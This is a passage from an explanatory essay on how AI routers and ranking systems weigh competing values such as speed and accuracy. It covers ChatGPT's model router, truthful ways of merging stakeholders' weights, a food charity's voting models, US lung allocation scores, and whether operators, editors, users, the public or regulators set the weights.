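Customers of one commercial router seem to care about speed, but the evidence doesn't show how they weigh it against accuracy. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, studied AI Ping, a Chinese service that sends requests to the various companies hosting open-weight models. In the last quarter of 2025, 77.1% of the default routing configurations they observed favoured performance, meaning how fast the text arrives rather than whether it is correct. Customers were mainly choosing between fast and cheap delivery of the same model. Most hosts charged close to the official price for popular models but varied widely in speed, so choosing speed often cost little extra.

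The figure counts configurations, so a customer who sent one request might count as much as one who sent a million. Several of the researchers work for the company behind AI Ping. The researchers did not test whether the hosts' answers were equally good, and they note that a host may run a compressed version of a model under its usual name. A router that picks the fastest host could therefore reduce accuracy without anyone deciding to.

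*RouteJudge* (Lai, Hu and Ye, 2026) starts from the view that people differ in how much delay and cost they will accept, so a router that does best on a benchmark may still suit many of them badly. On its platform, a user sets a budget, sees two anonymous answers and votes for one. The platform hides each model's delay until after the vote, so the votes don't show how long people would wait for the better answer.

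In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools, a tool can send the application a request to run a language model. This feature is called sampling. Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* (2026) describes three priorities that the tool's provider can attach to the request: low cost, speed and intelligence. Each runs from 0 to 1, and they need not add up to 1. One example sets cost at 0.3, speed at 0.8 and intelligence at 0.5.

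The application, which MCP calls the client, makes the final choice of model. Model Context Protocol's *Class ModelPreferences* describes the priorities as "always advisory" and leaves each application to interpret them and balance them against other considerations. Two applications can therefore pick different models in response to the same three numbers. This freedom is reasonable because the application supplies the model, and a tool that doesn't pay for it could request the best one every time. But the person waiting for the answer sets none of the numbers, although the standard recommends that a person be able to review and refuse each request.

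Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* lists sampling as deprecated in the release of July 28, 2026. It will keep working for at least twelve months, but new software should not adopt it. Model Context Protocol contributors wrote in the proposal that few applications supported sampling and that it was complex to build. They advised tool developers to call model providers directly. This gives developers full control over the choice of model, so the application no longer influences the trade-off between speed and accuracy.

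### ChatGPT's automatic router

OpenAI tried letting a router choose models for ChatGPT's users and has since largely given up on it. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI described a system with an efficient model for most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chose between them in real time. Users had previously chosen for themselves. 9to5Mac (2025) reported that the router didn't work for much of the first day, which chief executive Sam Altman said may have made GPT-5 seem less capable. *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) described the angry reaction. OpenAI soon brought back a menu with Auto, Fast and Thinking modes, according to *Sam Altman Addresses GPT-5 Rollout Issues, Brings Back GPT-4o for Users*.

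The router got more people to use slower, more careful models. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reports that the share of free users using reasoning models rose from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%. But the router was expensive to run and reportedly reduced the number of daily ChatGPT users.

On December 11, 2025, OpenAI stopped automatic switching between models for free users and for Go, its cheapest subscription, and made the fast GPT-5.2 Instant their default. OpenAI said it wanted to give users more control, according to Storyboard18's *ChatGPT free users shifted to GPT-5.2 Instant* (2025). Gizmodo attributed the change to costs in its headline, *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. Both reasons may be true, and the public evidence isn't enough to tell how much each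 mattered. If daily use did fall because of the wait for slower answers, many free users may have had little to lose from an error. They may also not have noticed that the slower answers were better, since a delay is easier to notice than an avoided mistake.

Paying users kept the router for longer. In March 2026, OpenAI moved it from the main menu to a settings menu, where people could switch it on or off, according to Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) show that automatic switching ended for the Plus and Pro plans on September 14.

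As of late October 2026, subscribers on those plans choose how long ChatGPT thinks with a slider, and more expensive plans unlock higher settings. Free and Go users get a fast model and a Think button for harder questions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* says the Business plan still has a setting that lets ChatGPT decide to think for longer. OpenAI also sells speed separately, through a $500-a-month plan introduced in September that includes an "Ultrafast" version of its GPT-6 Astra model for longer tasks and coding.

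OpenAI has kept the decision for itself where safety is involved. In September 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a post quoted by Willison (2025) that the system might move sensitive or emotional conversations to a reasoning model, one message at a time. OpenAI retired the general router a year later but kept automatic switching for safety.

### Comparing the remedies

To compare the possible rules, suppose 99 in every 100 questions are like the film question, where an error wastes a minute, and one is like the pharmacist's, where an error wastes two hours. The average loss is the waiting time plus the chance of an error times the time it wastes.

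| Rule | Loss on a film question | Loss on a pharmacist's question | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use the fast model | 8 seconds | 722 seconds | 15.1 seconds |
| Always use the slow model | 62 seconds | 276 seconds | 63.9 seconds |
| Use the slow model only when stakes are high | 8 seconds | 276 seconds | 10.7 seconds |

If each model performs the same on every question, a single weight on speed leads to one of the first two rules. An operator who tunes it to minimise the average loss will pick the fast model for everyone, and the pharmacist will get a wrong answer one time in ten. A single weight is better suited to large batches of similar requests where errors do little harm, such as sorting holiday photos.

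**An accuracy floor with speed second** means using the fastest model that is accurate enough. A floor of 95% sends both questions to the slow model and a floor of 85% sends both to the fast one, so a shared floor has the same weakness as a shared weight. Speed can't outweigh a floor, though, which matters when the person in a hurry isn't the one an error would hurt. A busy pharmacist might want to save a minute, but the patient bears the risk, so a hospital has good reason to set a floor for dose questions and prevent staff from lowering it.

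**A choice by stakes** has the lowest average loss in the table, but the router has to identify high-stakes questions. A question about mixing two drugs might come from a pharmacist or a crime novelist. If the router misses a fifth of the pharmacist's questions and needlessly slows 5% of the others, the average loss rises to 14.2 seconds, only slightly better than always using the fast model. Knowing the client helps a great deal, because a hospital can give errors a high weight in its profile, and the router then doesn't have to infer the stakes from the wording.

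**A quick answer followed by a checked one** avoids the need to guess the stakes. The film fan reads the first answer after 2 seconds and leaves, while the pharmacist waits for the second. Their losses are the same as if the system had recognized the stakes perfectly, but the operator pays for both models unless it stops the slow one when the user moves on. GPT-6 in ChatGPT has worked somewhat like this since October 2026. According to OpenAI, it can start answering while it is still thinking and then add what it finds.

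People may act on the first answer before the slow model has checked it. With these two models, 7 to 10 of every 100 first answers would be wrong and then corrected, and the slow model might replace up to 3 correct answers with wrong ones. The operator should label the first answer as unchecked and point out any change, because someone who has already read one answer may not read the next closely. For a drug dose, it would be safer to show nothing until the check is complete.

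**Asking the user** makes sense because users know the stakes best, but they rarely know how much more accurate the slow model would be on their question. Most also stay with the default. Before the router arrived, under 1% of free ChatGPT users used reasoning. A button is still useful for the few who know they need the slow model. It would help more if it appeared when the router predicted that the two models would give different answers, and showed an estimate of the wait.

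For a general assistant, the best default is probably to answer quickly and then check the answer, if the operator can afford to. If not, the operator should use the fast model for ordinary questions and let any user ask for more time. In either case, clients such as the hospital need their own minimum accuracy, measured on their own hard questions rather than averaged across all clients.

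## Combining the weights of people who disagree

Giving each client its own weights doesn't help when people have to share one ranking. A public website may show everyone the same results, and a charity can send a carload of food to only one address. If people want different weights, someone has to combine their weights into one set.

Suppose the hospital, the newsroom and a public health agency open a joint website about new treatments. The hospital and the newsroom propose the profiles they already use, and the agency proposes one in between. The table shows their weights, four merged versions, and which of the four sources about the new treatment each version ranks first.

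| | Reliability | Relevance | Recency | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | Review |
| Agency | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | Guidance |
| Newsroom | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | News report |
| Mean | 0.43 | 0.3 | 0.27 | Guidance |
| Mean, if the newsroom reports 0 for reliability | 0.37 | 0.3 | 0.33 | News report |
| Median of each attribute | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | Guidance |
| Median with phantoms | 0.47 | 0.3 | 0.23 | Guidance |

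### Means, medians and phantoms

*Truthful Budget Aggregation* (de Berg, Freeman and colleagues, 2024) points out that taking the mean amounts to giving each person an equal share of the total to allocate as they like. That makes the mean look fair, but it rewards exaggeration. The newsroom wants a weight of 0.2 on reliability, and the mean is 0.43. If the newsroom reports 0 and moves the 0.2 to recency, the mean falls to 0.37, which is closer to what it wants, and the news report replaces the guidance at the top of the ranking. The hospital then has a reason to exaggerate in the other direction.

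The median is harder to manipulate. The median of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 is 0.5, and it stays there if the newsroom reports any weight below 0.5. A report above 0.5 would only raise it.

In this example, the three medians happen to add up to 1, but often they don't. If three people want (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), the median is 0.2 for every attribute and the total is only 0.6. Dividing each median by the total gives a third each, but this rescaling once again lets people gain by lying. Suppose the wishes are (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), (0.2, 0.8, 0) and (0.2, 0, 0.8). The rescaled medians are again a third each. If the first person reports (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) instead, the medians become 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, which rescale to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, much closer to what the first person wanted.

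*Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2019) introduces a way to make the medians add up to 1 without rewarding lies. The paper is about how residents could divide a public budget between projects, which is mathematically the same problem as dividing a total weight of 1 between attributes. The method adds invented votes, called phantoms, to the real ones. It uses one more phantom than there are voters, so the website's three partners would need four.

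In the version they call independent markets, the phantoms start at 0 and spread out evenly, at 0, *t*, 2*t* and 3*t*, with none going above 1. For each attribute, the rule takes the median of the three real votes and the four phantoms. As *t* grows, the medians rise, and the rule stops when they add up to 1. For the website, this happens when *t* is 0.233:

- reliability: 0, 0.2, 0.233, **0.467**, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7
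- relevance: 0, 0.233, 0.3, **0.3**, 0.3, 0.467, 0.7
- recency: 0, 0.1, 0.2, **0.233**, 0.467, 0.5, 0.7

If the newsroom reports 0 for reliability and 0.7 for recency, the middle numbers stay the same, so it gains nothing.

Freeman and colleagues prove that nobody can gain by lying under this kind of rule. Suppose first that the phantoms stay still while one person switches from an honest report to a false one. A median moves only if the report crosses it, so any movement is away from what that person wants. The phantoms then shift to bring the total back to 1, which can move the result back towards what the person wants, but never by more than the first step moved it away.

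### The price of honest reports

The independent markets rule can return one set of weights even when everyone would prefer another. If one person wants (0.8, 0.2, 0) and another wants (0.8, 0, 0.2), the rule returns (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), although both asked for 0.8 on the first attribute. Both would prefer (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). A rule is called Pareto-optimal if it never returns weights that could be improved in this way.

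This failure can reverse a ranking that both people agree on. Suppose source X scores 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2 on the three attributes, and source Y scores 0.7, 0.9 and 0.9. Each person's weights put X ahead by 0.76 to 0.74, but the merged weights put Y ahead by 0.78 to 0.62. Taking the mean of the weights can't cause this reversal, because if X leads under everyone's weights, it also leads under their average.

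Another phantom rule is Pareto-optimal. It moves the phantoms from 0 to 1 one at a time and picks the weights with the smallest total distance from everyone's wishes. But it can give a narrow majority everything. If 100 people want all the weight on reliability and 99 want it all on recency, reliability gets all of it. The independent markets rule would split the weight 100 to 99, a property that Freeman and colleagues call proportionality.

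No phantom rule is both proportional and Pareto-optimal when there are enough attributes. De Berg and colleagues report that *Optimal Budget Aggregation with Star-Shaped Preference Domains* (2024) extended this result to all truthful rules, so an operator who wants truthfulness, proportionality and Pareto optimality has to give up one. With only two attributes, evenly spaced phantoms provide all three.

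De Berg and colleagues also measured how much the weights set by truthful rules can differ from the mean. They considered rules that treat all people and all attributes alike and whose weights don't jump when a report changes slightly. With three attributes, every such rule will in some case set a weight that differs from the mean by 1/3 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is a large error if people consider the mean fair.

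The proofs that lying doesn't help also assume that each person judges a result by adding up the differences between the merged weights and their own. A publisher that cares only about where its own article ranks might still gain by lying. For a few colleagues who trust each other and can see one another's reports, the mean is probably good enough. Phantoms are more useful when many people submit weights privately and have something to gain.

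### Voting on rankings

The partners could also each rank the sources using their own weights, then vote. Under the Borda rule, each voter's last choice gets 0 points, the next one up gets 1, and so on. The hospital ranks the review first, followed by the guidance, the news report and the preprint. The agency swaps the first two. The newsroom ranks the news report first, followed by the preprint, the guidance and the review. The guidance wins with 6 points, the review and the news report get 5 each, and the preprint gets 2.

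If the preprint is withdrawn, the guidance gets 4 points, the review 3 and the news report 2. The review now beats the news report, although nobody has changed their mind about either. The preprint had helped the news report because the newsroom ranked it between the news report and the review, which widened the points gap between the two.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that problems of this kind are unavoidable. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) reviews Arrow's conditions. A voting rule should work for any set of individual rankings and always produce a complete, consistent order, and its order of two candidates should depend only on how people rank those two. When there are at least three candidates, the only rules that meet these conditions and respect unanimous preferences are dictatorships, in which one voter's ranking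 always decides. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite later proved that if a rule picks a single winner and at least three candidates can win, either one voter always decides or someone can sometimes gain by misreporting their ranking.

Neither theorem applies directly to merging weights, because weights contain information that rankings leave out. The hospital's weights show how much it prefers the review to the news report, not just that it does. If the attributes have fixed scales, withdrawing the preprint can't change the order of the other sources under merged weights. The conflict between truthfulness, proportionality and Pareto optimality does apply. Merging also requires all the partners to set their weights for the same scales.

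Some systems have features of both approaches. Developers often don't know people's weights, only which answers they prefer, and they fit a single set of weights to everyone's choices. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) calls this problem linear social choice, because both the individual rankings and the combined one must come from weighted sums. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes a finding from this research that even the best-fitting weights can rank one answer above another when everyone prefers the second. A rule based on Copeland's method, which counts how many head-to-head contests each candidate wins, avoids this. But the ranking people want may still be one that no weighted sum can produce, as with the balanced draft that no weights could put first.

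Voting works well when people can judge the candidates but can't agree on scales, or when some of them don't think in weighted sums. Merged weights are better when the operator needs one profile to publish and apply to candidates nobody has seen yet.

### A food charity's voting models

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, collects surplus food from shops and other donors. Its dispatchers choose a recipient organisation, such as a food pantry, and a volunteer drives the food there. The dispatchers were overworked and tended to choose convenient recipients, so 20% of the recipients got 70% of the donations. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) describe spending a year helping the people involved design an algorithm to recommend recipients.

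The final algorithm used 23 models, each representing one participant (or, in one case, a couple). There were three models for staff, eight for recipient organisations, six for volunteers and six for donors. The models scored possible recipients on attributes such as travel time, the neighbourhood's poverty rate and weeks since the last donation.

Each participant first answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two recipients should get a donation, and a program inferred a model's weights from the answers. Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rules and then chose the model that represented them better. Ten chose the inferred weights. One chose a written rule even though it predicted only 76% of new answers correctly, compared with 90% for the inferred weights, because they thought policy should come from principles and not from case-by-case decisions. One staff member's written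 rule favoured poor areas, while their answers favoured short journeys. They chose the inferred weights because they thought these were closer to what mattered in practice.

For each donation, every model ranks all eligible recipients, and the Borda rule combines the rankings. The researchers picked this rule partly because it is robust to errors in the models. A dispatcher sees the top twelve and makes the final choice.

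The researchers asked participants how much each group's votes should count. All but one thought it should depend on the group's role. The researchers averaged the answers, then divided each group's share equally among its models.

| Group | Models | Share with equal votes | Share used | Votes per model, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 3 | 13% | 46% | 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 35% | 24% | 3.0 |
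| Volunteers | 6 | 26% | 19% | 3.2 |
| Donors | 6 | 26% | 11% | 1.8 |

One staff member therefore counted about five times as much as someone from a recipient organisation. Thirteen of the 15 participants, including some who were not staff, gave staff the largest share, reasoning that staff run the operation and know the most about it. Even the donors gave donors the smallest share, or one tied for smallest, because donors have no further role once the food leaves.

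The researchers tested the algorithm on 1,760 past donations. The half of recipients who got the least would have received about 20% of the donations, instead of 5% under the dispatchers. The median donation would have gone to an area with a poverty rate of 21.6% instead of 18.3%. The median journey would have been 5.5 miles instead of 6.15.

These results are simulated, so they don't show whether recipients would have accepted the food or volunteers would have turned up. They also don't show that voting was responsible. A computer can consider every eligible recipient each time, while a busy dispatcher remembers a few, so weights set by the staff alone, which the researchers didn't test, might have done almost as well.

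The evidence that taking part changed people's views is more direct, though it comes from interviews with a small group of willing participants. They said that involving several groups made the algorithm seem fairer. Staff discovered that they disagreed among themselves about whether larger organisations should get priority. One volunteer still thought the algorithm was fair but trusted the charity less after seeing how little weight its staff put on poverty, income and access to food.

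### Points for a lung

The United States ranks patients for donated lungs by a weighted sum. This ranking isn't an AI system, but it has an unusually full public record of how people set the weights. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which makes the rules, introduced the score in March 2023 to replace a system that sorted patients into categories with hard boundaries.

In the summer of 2020, OPTN invited the public to compare the attributes in pairs, and 196 people did so. *Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise* (Alcorn, 2020) reports the results. OPTN's lung committee reviewed them and then repeated the exercise itself. OPTN (2021) published the committee's weights. The last two columns come from OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025).

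| Attribute | Public, 2020 | Committee | Policy from March 2023 | Policy from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency (expected survival without a transplant) | 18 | 29 | 25 | 23.61 |
| Expected survival after a transplant | 19 | 13 | 25 | 23.61 |
| Difficulty of finding a match (blood type, immune system, height) | 18 | 17 | 15 | 14.17 |
| Being under 18 | 22 | 31 | 20 | 18.89 |
| Having donated an organ | 11 | 4 | 5 | 4.72 |
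| Closeness to the donor hospital | 10 | 6 | 10 | 15 |

(The public figures add up to 98.)

The policy's weights match neither the public's nor the committee's. The policy gives survival after a transplant more weight than either group did, but it also measures survival over five years instead of one. Between the exercise and the final policy, the committee asked for simulations of different weights. Valapour and colleagues ran simulations for the committee and estimated the effects on deaths on the waiting list, survival after transplants and the hospitals themselves. Looking at consequences before fixing the weights is sensible, because people comparing "urgency" with "survival" in the abstract can't know how many deaths a change of five points would cause. It also means that the public exercise informed the weights without determining them.

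OPTN also estimated the weights implicit in the old system, and got 81% for distance. That figure came from comparing a patient at the donor hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away. With more realistic distances, the weight was far lower, though still the highest.

The published weights don't show how quickly points build up within each attribute. Urgency and survival after a transplant have equal weights, but OPTN's formulas convert them to points differently. Under the 2023 policy, a patient expected to survive half of the next year without a transplant got 4.2 of the 25 points for urgency, while one expected to survive half of the five years after a transplant got 12.5 of the 25 for survival. Urgency points rise steeply as expected survival approaches zero, so they mainly help people who would otherwise die very soon.

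OPTN has corrected the policy twice. In September 2023 it changed the blood-type part to improve access for patients with type O blood, who can normally accept lungs only from type O donors. The second correction followed evidence that organs were increasingly going to patients out of the official order. A federal agency found in October 2025 that this increase correlated with the new policy, though that doesn't prove the 2023 weights caused it. That November, OPTN's board approved an emergency change to favour nearby hospitals, hoping that simpler logistics would mean fewer organs were given out of order. The change took effect in May 2026 and expires after a year unless the board renews or replaces it.

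The emergency change raised the weight on closeness from 10 to 15 and cut all the others by the same proportion. OPTN's *Guide to Calculating Lung Composite Allocation Score* notes that the rounded weights now add up to 99.9999. OPTN also replaced the distance scale, which had a much larger effect that the published weights don't show. Under the old formulas, a hospital 400 nautical miles from the donor got about 1.25 points more than one 1,000 miles away. Raising the weight alone would have increased that lead to about 1.9 points. With the new scale, it is 9 points, nearly twice what a patient gets for having donated an organ.

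### Who counts, and for how much

Every method of merging or voting starts with a list of stakeholders and a share for each. Suppose a second newsroom with the same profile joins the website. The mean weight on reliability falls from 0.43 to 0.375, almost as far as when the first newsroom lied, and the news report moves to the top. Phantoms don't prevent this, since independent markets gives reliability 0.35 with four partners. The rule stops people from gaining by misreporting their wishes, but it doesn't determine whether two newsrooms should count as one stakeholder or two.

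In the lung exercise, hospital professionals made up 44% of the respondents and patients, including families, made up 31%. Alcorn reported the results both with every person counting equally and with six groups counting equally. Counting the groups equally prevents hospital professionals from dominating, but it also cuts the patients' share from 31% to 17%. The other four groups averaged about 12 members, so each of their members counted about seven times as much as a hospital professional. One of these groups, staff of the organisations that recover organs, ranked past living donors first, while every other group ranked them last or second to last.

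Some of the people most affected had little or no say. Most of the patient group in the lung exercise had received a transplant or were relatives of someone who had, so people still waiting were a minority even within that group. In the food project, the clients who would eat the food had no vote. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues explain that the charity had no contact details for clients and that clients knew little about how it worked, so staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them. All but one of the participants were white. The researchers planned to include clients and recruit more minority participants later.

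The charity's staff know the operation well, which is a good reason to give them a large say on practical questions, such as whether volunteers will accept a long drive. Even on that question, one staff member found that volunteers cared less about travel time than expected. Knowing the operation is a weaker reason to let staff decide how much weight a long drive should get relative to a neighbourhood's poverty. Hungry families can judge that at least as well, and they have more at stake. An operator can consult the experts on how to score each attribute and give the people affected a larger share in setting the weights.

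A group's share of the votes also doesn't guarantee it the same share of the results. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examine whether averaging people's weights is fair. Suppose 80% of people care only about reliability and 20% only about recency, so the average weights are 0.8 and 0.2. When the two groups prefer different sources, the minority's choice ranks higher only if the difference in recency is more than four times the difference in reliability. If the two differences are independent and equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, that happens in 12.5% of disputes, which is less than the minority's 20% share of the votes.

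*Tournesol* (2022), which takes the food project as inspiration for recommending online content, asks who gets to decide what is "good". Even if that question is put to a vote, someone still has to decide who votes on the shares. The food project averaged its participants' answers, but the researchers and the charity had chosen which groups to invite.

Sometimes the partners don't have to settle the shares completely. On the joint website, using the mean, the guidance comes first if all three partners count equally or if either the hospital or the agency counts double. It loses first place only if the newsroom counts double. If only the top result matters, the partners need to discuss only whether the newsroom should have a double share.

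## Who may set and change the weights

If the newsroom asks for a double share on the joint website, somebody needs the authority to refuse. Every ranking has such a person or body, even if nobody named one, because someone can change the weights. This authority could belong to the company that runs the system, professionals who know the material, the users, the public or a regulator. Most systems divide it among several of these.

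### The owner or operator

The case for letting the operator set the weights is mostly practical. The operator has the data, can try a change on a small group first, and can reverse a bad one within hours. It is also the easiest party to hold responsible, since most legal duties about ranking fall on it. When Facebook's weight on angry reactions turned out to favour misinformation, only Facebook could cut that weight to zero.

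But operators have interests of their own, as Zuckerberg's reluctance to give up interaction to reduce false content showed. Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system* describes a cruder case at Twitter in February 2023. After Musk and President Biden both tweeted support for the same Super Bowl team, Biden's tweet got nearly 29 million impressions and Musk's a little over 9 million. Musk's deputies warned engineers that they would lose their jobs if they didn't fix the problem, and roughly 80 people worked on it through the night. By Monday afternoon, Twitter had boosted Musk's tweets by a factor of 1,000 and exempted them from its quality filters and from the rule that stops one account flooding a feed.

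If that factor multiplied the ordinary score, it made the other weights irrelevant to Musk's posts. Under the weights Twitter published the following month, a Musk tweet with a 5% chance of a like and no chance of any other engagement would score 0.025, or 25 after the boost. Someone else's tweet that the viewer was certain to like and reply to would score 14 (0.5 + 13.5).

Musk called the report "bogus" and threatened to go after the employee he believed was its source, according to Fortune (2023). But Platformer had internal documents and interviews, and Nickels (2023) reports in *Twitter data appears to support claims new algorithm inflated reach* that data a Queensland University of Technology researcher collected from Twitter appear to support Platformer's account. Platformer also reported that Twitter soon lowered the factor but kept a boost.

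An operator's expertise is a weak safeguard when the owner can fire the experts. Some engineers thought Musk's tweets were appearing only about half as often as they should have, so there may have been a real fault. An ordinary review could have found the cause and corrected it for every affected account. But Musk had fired a senior engineer the week before for suggesting that people were losing interest in him, so the remaining staff had little reason to propose a dull explanation.

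Publishing the code reveals a preference only if it is written there. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher quoted in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, says earlier versions showed a preference for Musk's posts. Twitter said in 2023 that the labels people had found only collected statistics. Wiedemann argues that an owner no longer needs to write a preference into the code, because a model trained on engagement can learn a slant. X has since published its weights, but the authority to set weights by hand still doesn't cover what the model has learned.

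### Professionals

Sveriges Radio, Sweden's public radio broadcaster, gives much of the job to its editors. *This Swedish Radio algorithm gets reporters out in society* (Zachrison, 2020), written by the broadcaster's head of digital news development, describes how editors rate each story on three criteria before publication. They grade its news value as light, standard, large or extraordinary. They assess its public service value, such as whether the reporter went to the scene and whether the people affected speak. They also decide whether it will stay relevant for a short, standard or long time.

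Software turns the ratings into points, which start falling as soon as the story is out. An important story might begin with 25 points and top the list, but within a few hours an average new story will overtake it. Editors used to reorder Sveriges Radio's about 40 news playlists and websites by hand all day. The local desks do the rating because, in Zachrison's view, they know their audiences best and are less likely to favour the big cities.

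The local desks supply the scores, but one company-wide formula sets how much each score counts. A local editor can call a story large but can't make size count for more than freshness. The desks also rated most stories "standard", which Zachrison admits made the mix less dynamic. Because these ratings hardly varied, they lost most of their effective weight, and the ranking depended mostly on freshness.

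Professionals can defend values that clicks don't measure, but nobody has asked the audience, and the professionals' own work is scored too. *Managing Public Service*, a study based on observation and interviews with managers, found that Sveriges Radio used the project to produce data about its journalists' activities as well as to sort news. *From algorithmic value to journalistic practice* (2026) followed the broadcaster from 2018 to 2023 and found that the system affected the organisation mainly through its categories rather than through the sorting. Reporters spent less time at their desks and looked for sounds that conveyed place and presence. Managers used the resulting data to audit continuously and to intervene.

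Zachrison counted the extra time outdoors as a success, and it probably is one for a broadcaster that wants to hear from neglected places. But reporters may learn to add on-location sound instead of improving their reporting. The system has lasted. The Fix's *What can newsrooms learn from Swedish Radio AI strategy?* (2024) describes editors using the same three criteria in an operation with 33 newsrooms.

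Other European public broadcasters have a language model score stories. According to YepNews, their Public Service Algorithm helps editors find stories with qualities such as cross-border relevance, diversity and in-depth analysis. This saves editors time, but it moves authority to whoever writes the definitions the model applies.

### Users

Users know things about their own purposes that owners and editors can't see. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite research showing that some people want to avoid unreliable content entirely, while others want to see what their relatives are reading so they can discuss it with them. Both groups may click on the same posts. Without proper controls, people resort to guesswork, such as liking unrelated posts in the hope of pushing unwanted ones down.

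MySky, a feed for the social network Bluesky, lets users choose where posts come from, including accounts they follow, posts those accounts have liked, topics they have engaged with, and posts popular elsewhere on the network. Users also set how much weight predicted engagement gets relative to constructiveness. The constructiveness score rewards signs of reasoning, personal experience, curiosity, compassion and respect, and gives less weight to generalisation, scapegoating, moral outrage and toxicity (Tech and Social Cohesion, *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed*, 2026).

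Suppose an angry post scores 0.9 for engagement and 0.2 for constructiveness, a thoughtful one scores 0.5 and 0.8, and the feed adds the weighted scores. The angry post ranks higher if engagement has more than 60% of the weight, and the thoughtful one ranks higher if it has less. The user sets the weights, but the constructiveness scores still depend on MySky's definition of constructive. A user who thinks moral outrage is the right response to an injustice can't change that definition with the sliders.

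More than 60,000 people were using the MySky feed by the end of August 2026. This count includes all users, whether or not they have moved a slider, and people who seek out an alternative feed are already unusual.

### Why the default decides for most people

Few people use such controls on ordinary platforms. Only a few percent use buttons like "see less like this", and under 1% of free ChatGPT users chose a reasoning model before OpenAI's router began choosing for them. People using *Compass* hardly ever refined their preferences unless prompted. The highest figure comes from Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X's feed, where about a quarter of participants had already switched to the chronological version. This may be because X, though it opens on the algorithmic feed, offers the alternative in a visible tab rather than deep in a menu. People who volunteer for a study of their feeds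 may also be more willing than most to change them.

People may leave a setting alone without agreeing with it. In a 2003 experiment, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people whether they would be organ donors. When they had to opt in, 42% agreed, compared with 82% when they had to opt out and 79% when there was no default. Many of those who didn't opt in would therefore have agreed if they had been made to choose. Changing a default takes effort, and people may also read the default as a recommendation. Users of a ranking system face a further obstacle because they can't see the posts that another setting would have shown them.

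When few users change their weights, whoever sets the default also has more influence over the average weight than those users do. If 5% of users set their own weights, lowering the default weight on recency by 0.1 lowers the average across all users by 0.095. The 5% would each have to lower their weight by 1.9 to have the same effect, which is impossible on a scale from 0 to 1.

An operator should therefore choose a default as carefully as if nobody could change it. One sensible method is to show a random sample of users several profiles, with none preselected, and base the default on what they pick. If people complain, the operator can then point to those users' choices rather than its own preference.

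### People who did not choose

Even a user who sets every slider carefully can't settle how the ranking should treat other people. If someone turns engagement up and argues with every infuriating post, the system learns that such posts get replies and may show them to more people. Ranking also affects the people and businesses that the content is about. A hotel that falls to the third page loses bookings, and a person under attack online suffers more if the attacks spread, whatever the readers prefer.

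Ranking can also affect people other than the reader by changing hostility between political groups. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested alternative rankings with nearly 10,000 users of Facebook, X and Reddit over six months. According to Tech and Social Cohesion, one of the strongest approaches, which promoted posts that bridge groups and made toxic material less prominent, reduced users' dislike of the other political side. Everyone who lives or votes alongside those users may benefit. But researchers selected the rankings, so the result doesn't show that users would choose them on their own.

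User control therefore suits choices that mostly affect the person making them, such as the mix of sport and local news. It is much less adequate for a nurse's search results, because the patient bears the risk.

### The public

People affected by a system have a good claim to be heard even if they never use it. The food charity gave donors and recipients a vote, and the organ network invited anyone to compare its criteria, though only 196 people did.

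Low turnout is the usual problem with user votes. From 2009, Facebook let its users vote on changes to its policies and promised to treat the result as binding if 30% took part. In December 2012, 88% of voters opposed a package of changes that included abolishing the votes, but only about 669,000 of roughly a billion users (0.07%) had voted. Facebook then ended the votes.

A small panel, drawn at random and paid to study the question, would avoid that problem. Its members could see how different weights change real lists before choosing, which hardly anyone would do for an online poll. The operator would still have an advantage if it wrote the questions and picked the examples, so somebody else should do both. Panels take weeks, so they are suitable for setting a default or a limit but not for correcting a weight urgently.

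### Regulators

A regulator can protect people who have no bargaining power, and it can bind competing companies equally, so that none of them loses business by behaving better. For example, the EU's Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, to let hotels offer different prices elsewhere. On September 28, 2026, after talks with Booking.com, the European Commission published the company's new measures. TTG Italia's *Booking.com, le misure adottate con l'intervento Ue* ("Booking.com, the measures adopted after EU intervention") reports that Booking.com promised more transparency about its ranking. The company also stopped considering a hotel's prices elsewhere when deciding whether the hotel qualifies for a discount that Booking.com pays for. Reporter.gr's *Booking.com* adds that those prices don't affect the default ranking either.

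In effect, the weight on outside prices is zero, and Booking.com sets all the other weights. Regulators are probably best at removing criteria, since a ban is easier to write and check than a rule setting the right weight for cleanliness or location. Even a ban takes some work to check, and HOTREC, the European hotel association, welcomed the measures but said it needed time to judge their effect.

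Regulators see less of the system than its operator does, and they act slowly. A government that could set every weight could use them to promote its own side. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that a platform or government could use their method to force values on a population. For these reasons, most ranking law requires companies to provide explanations and choices but lets them set the weights.

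### What EU law requires

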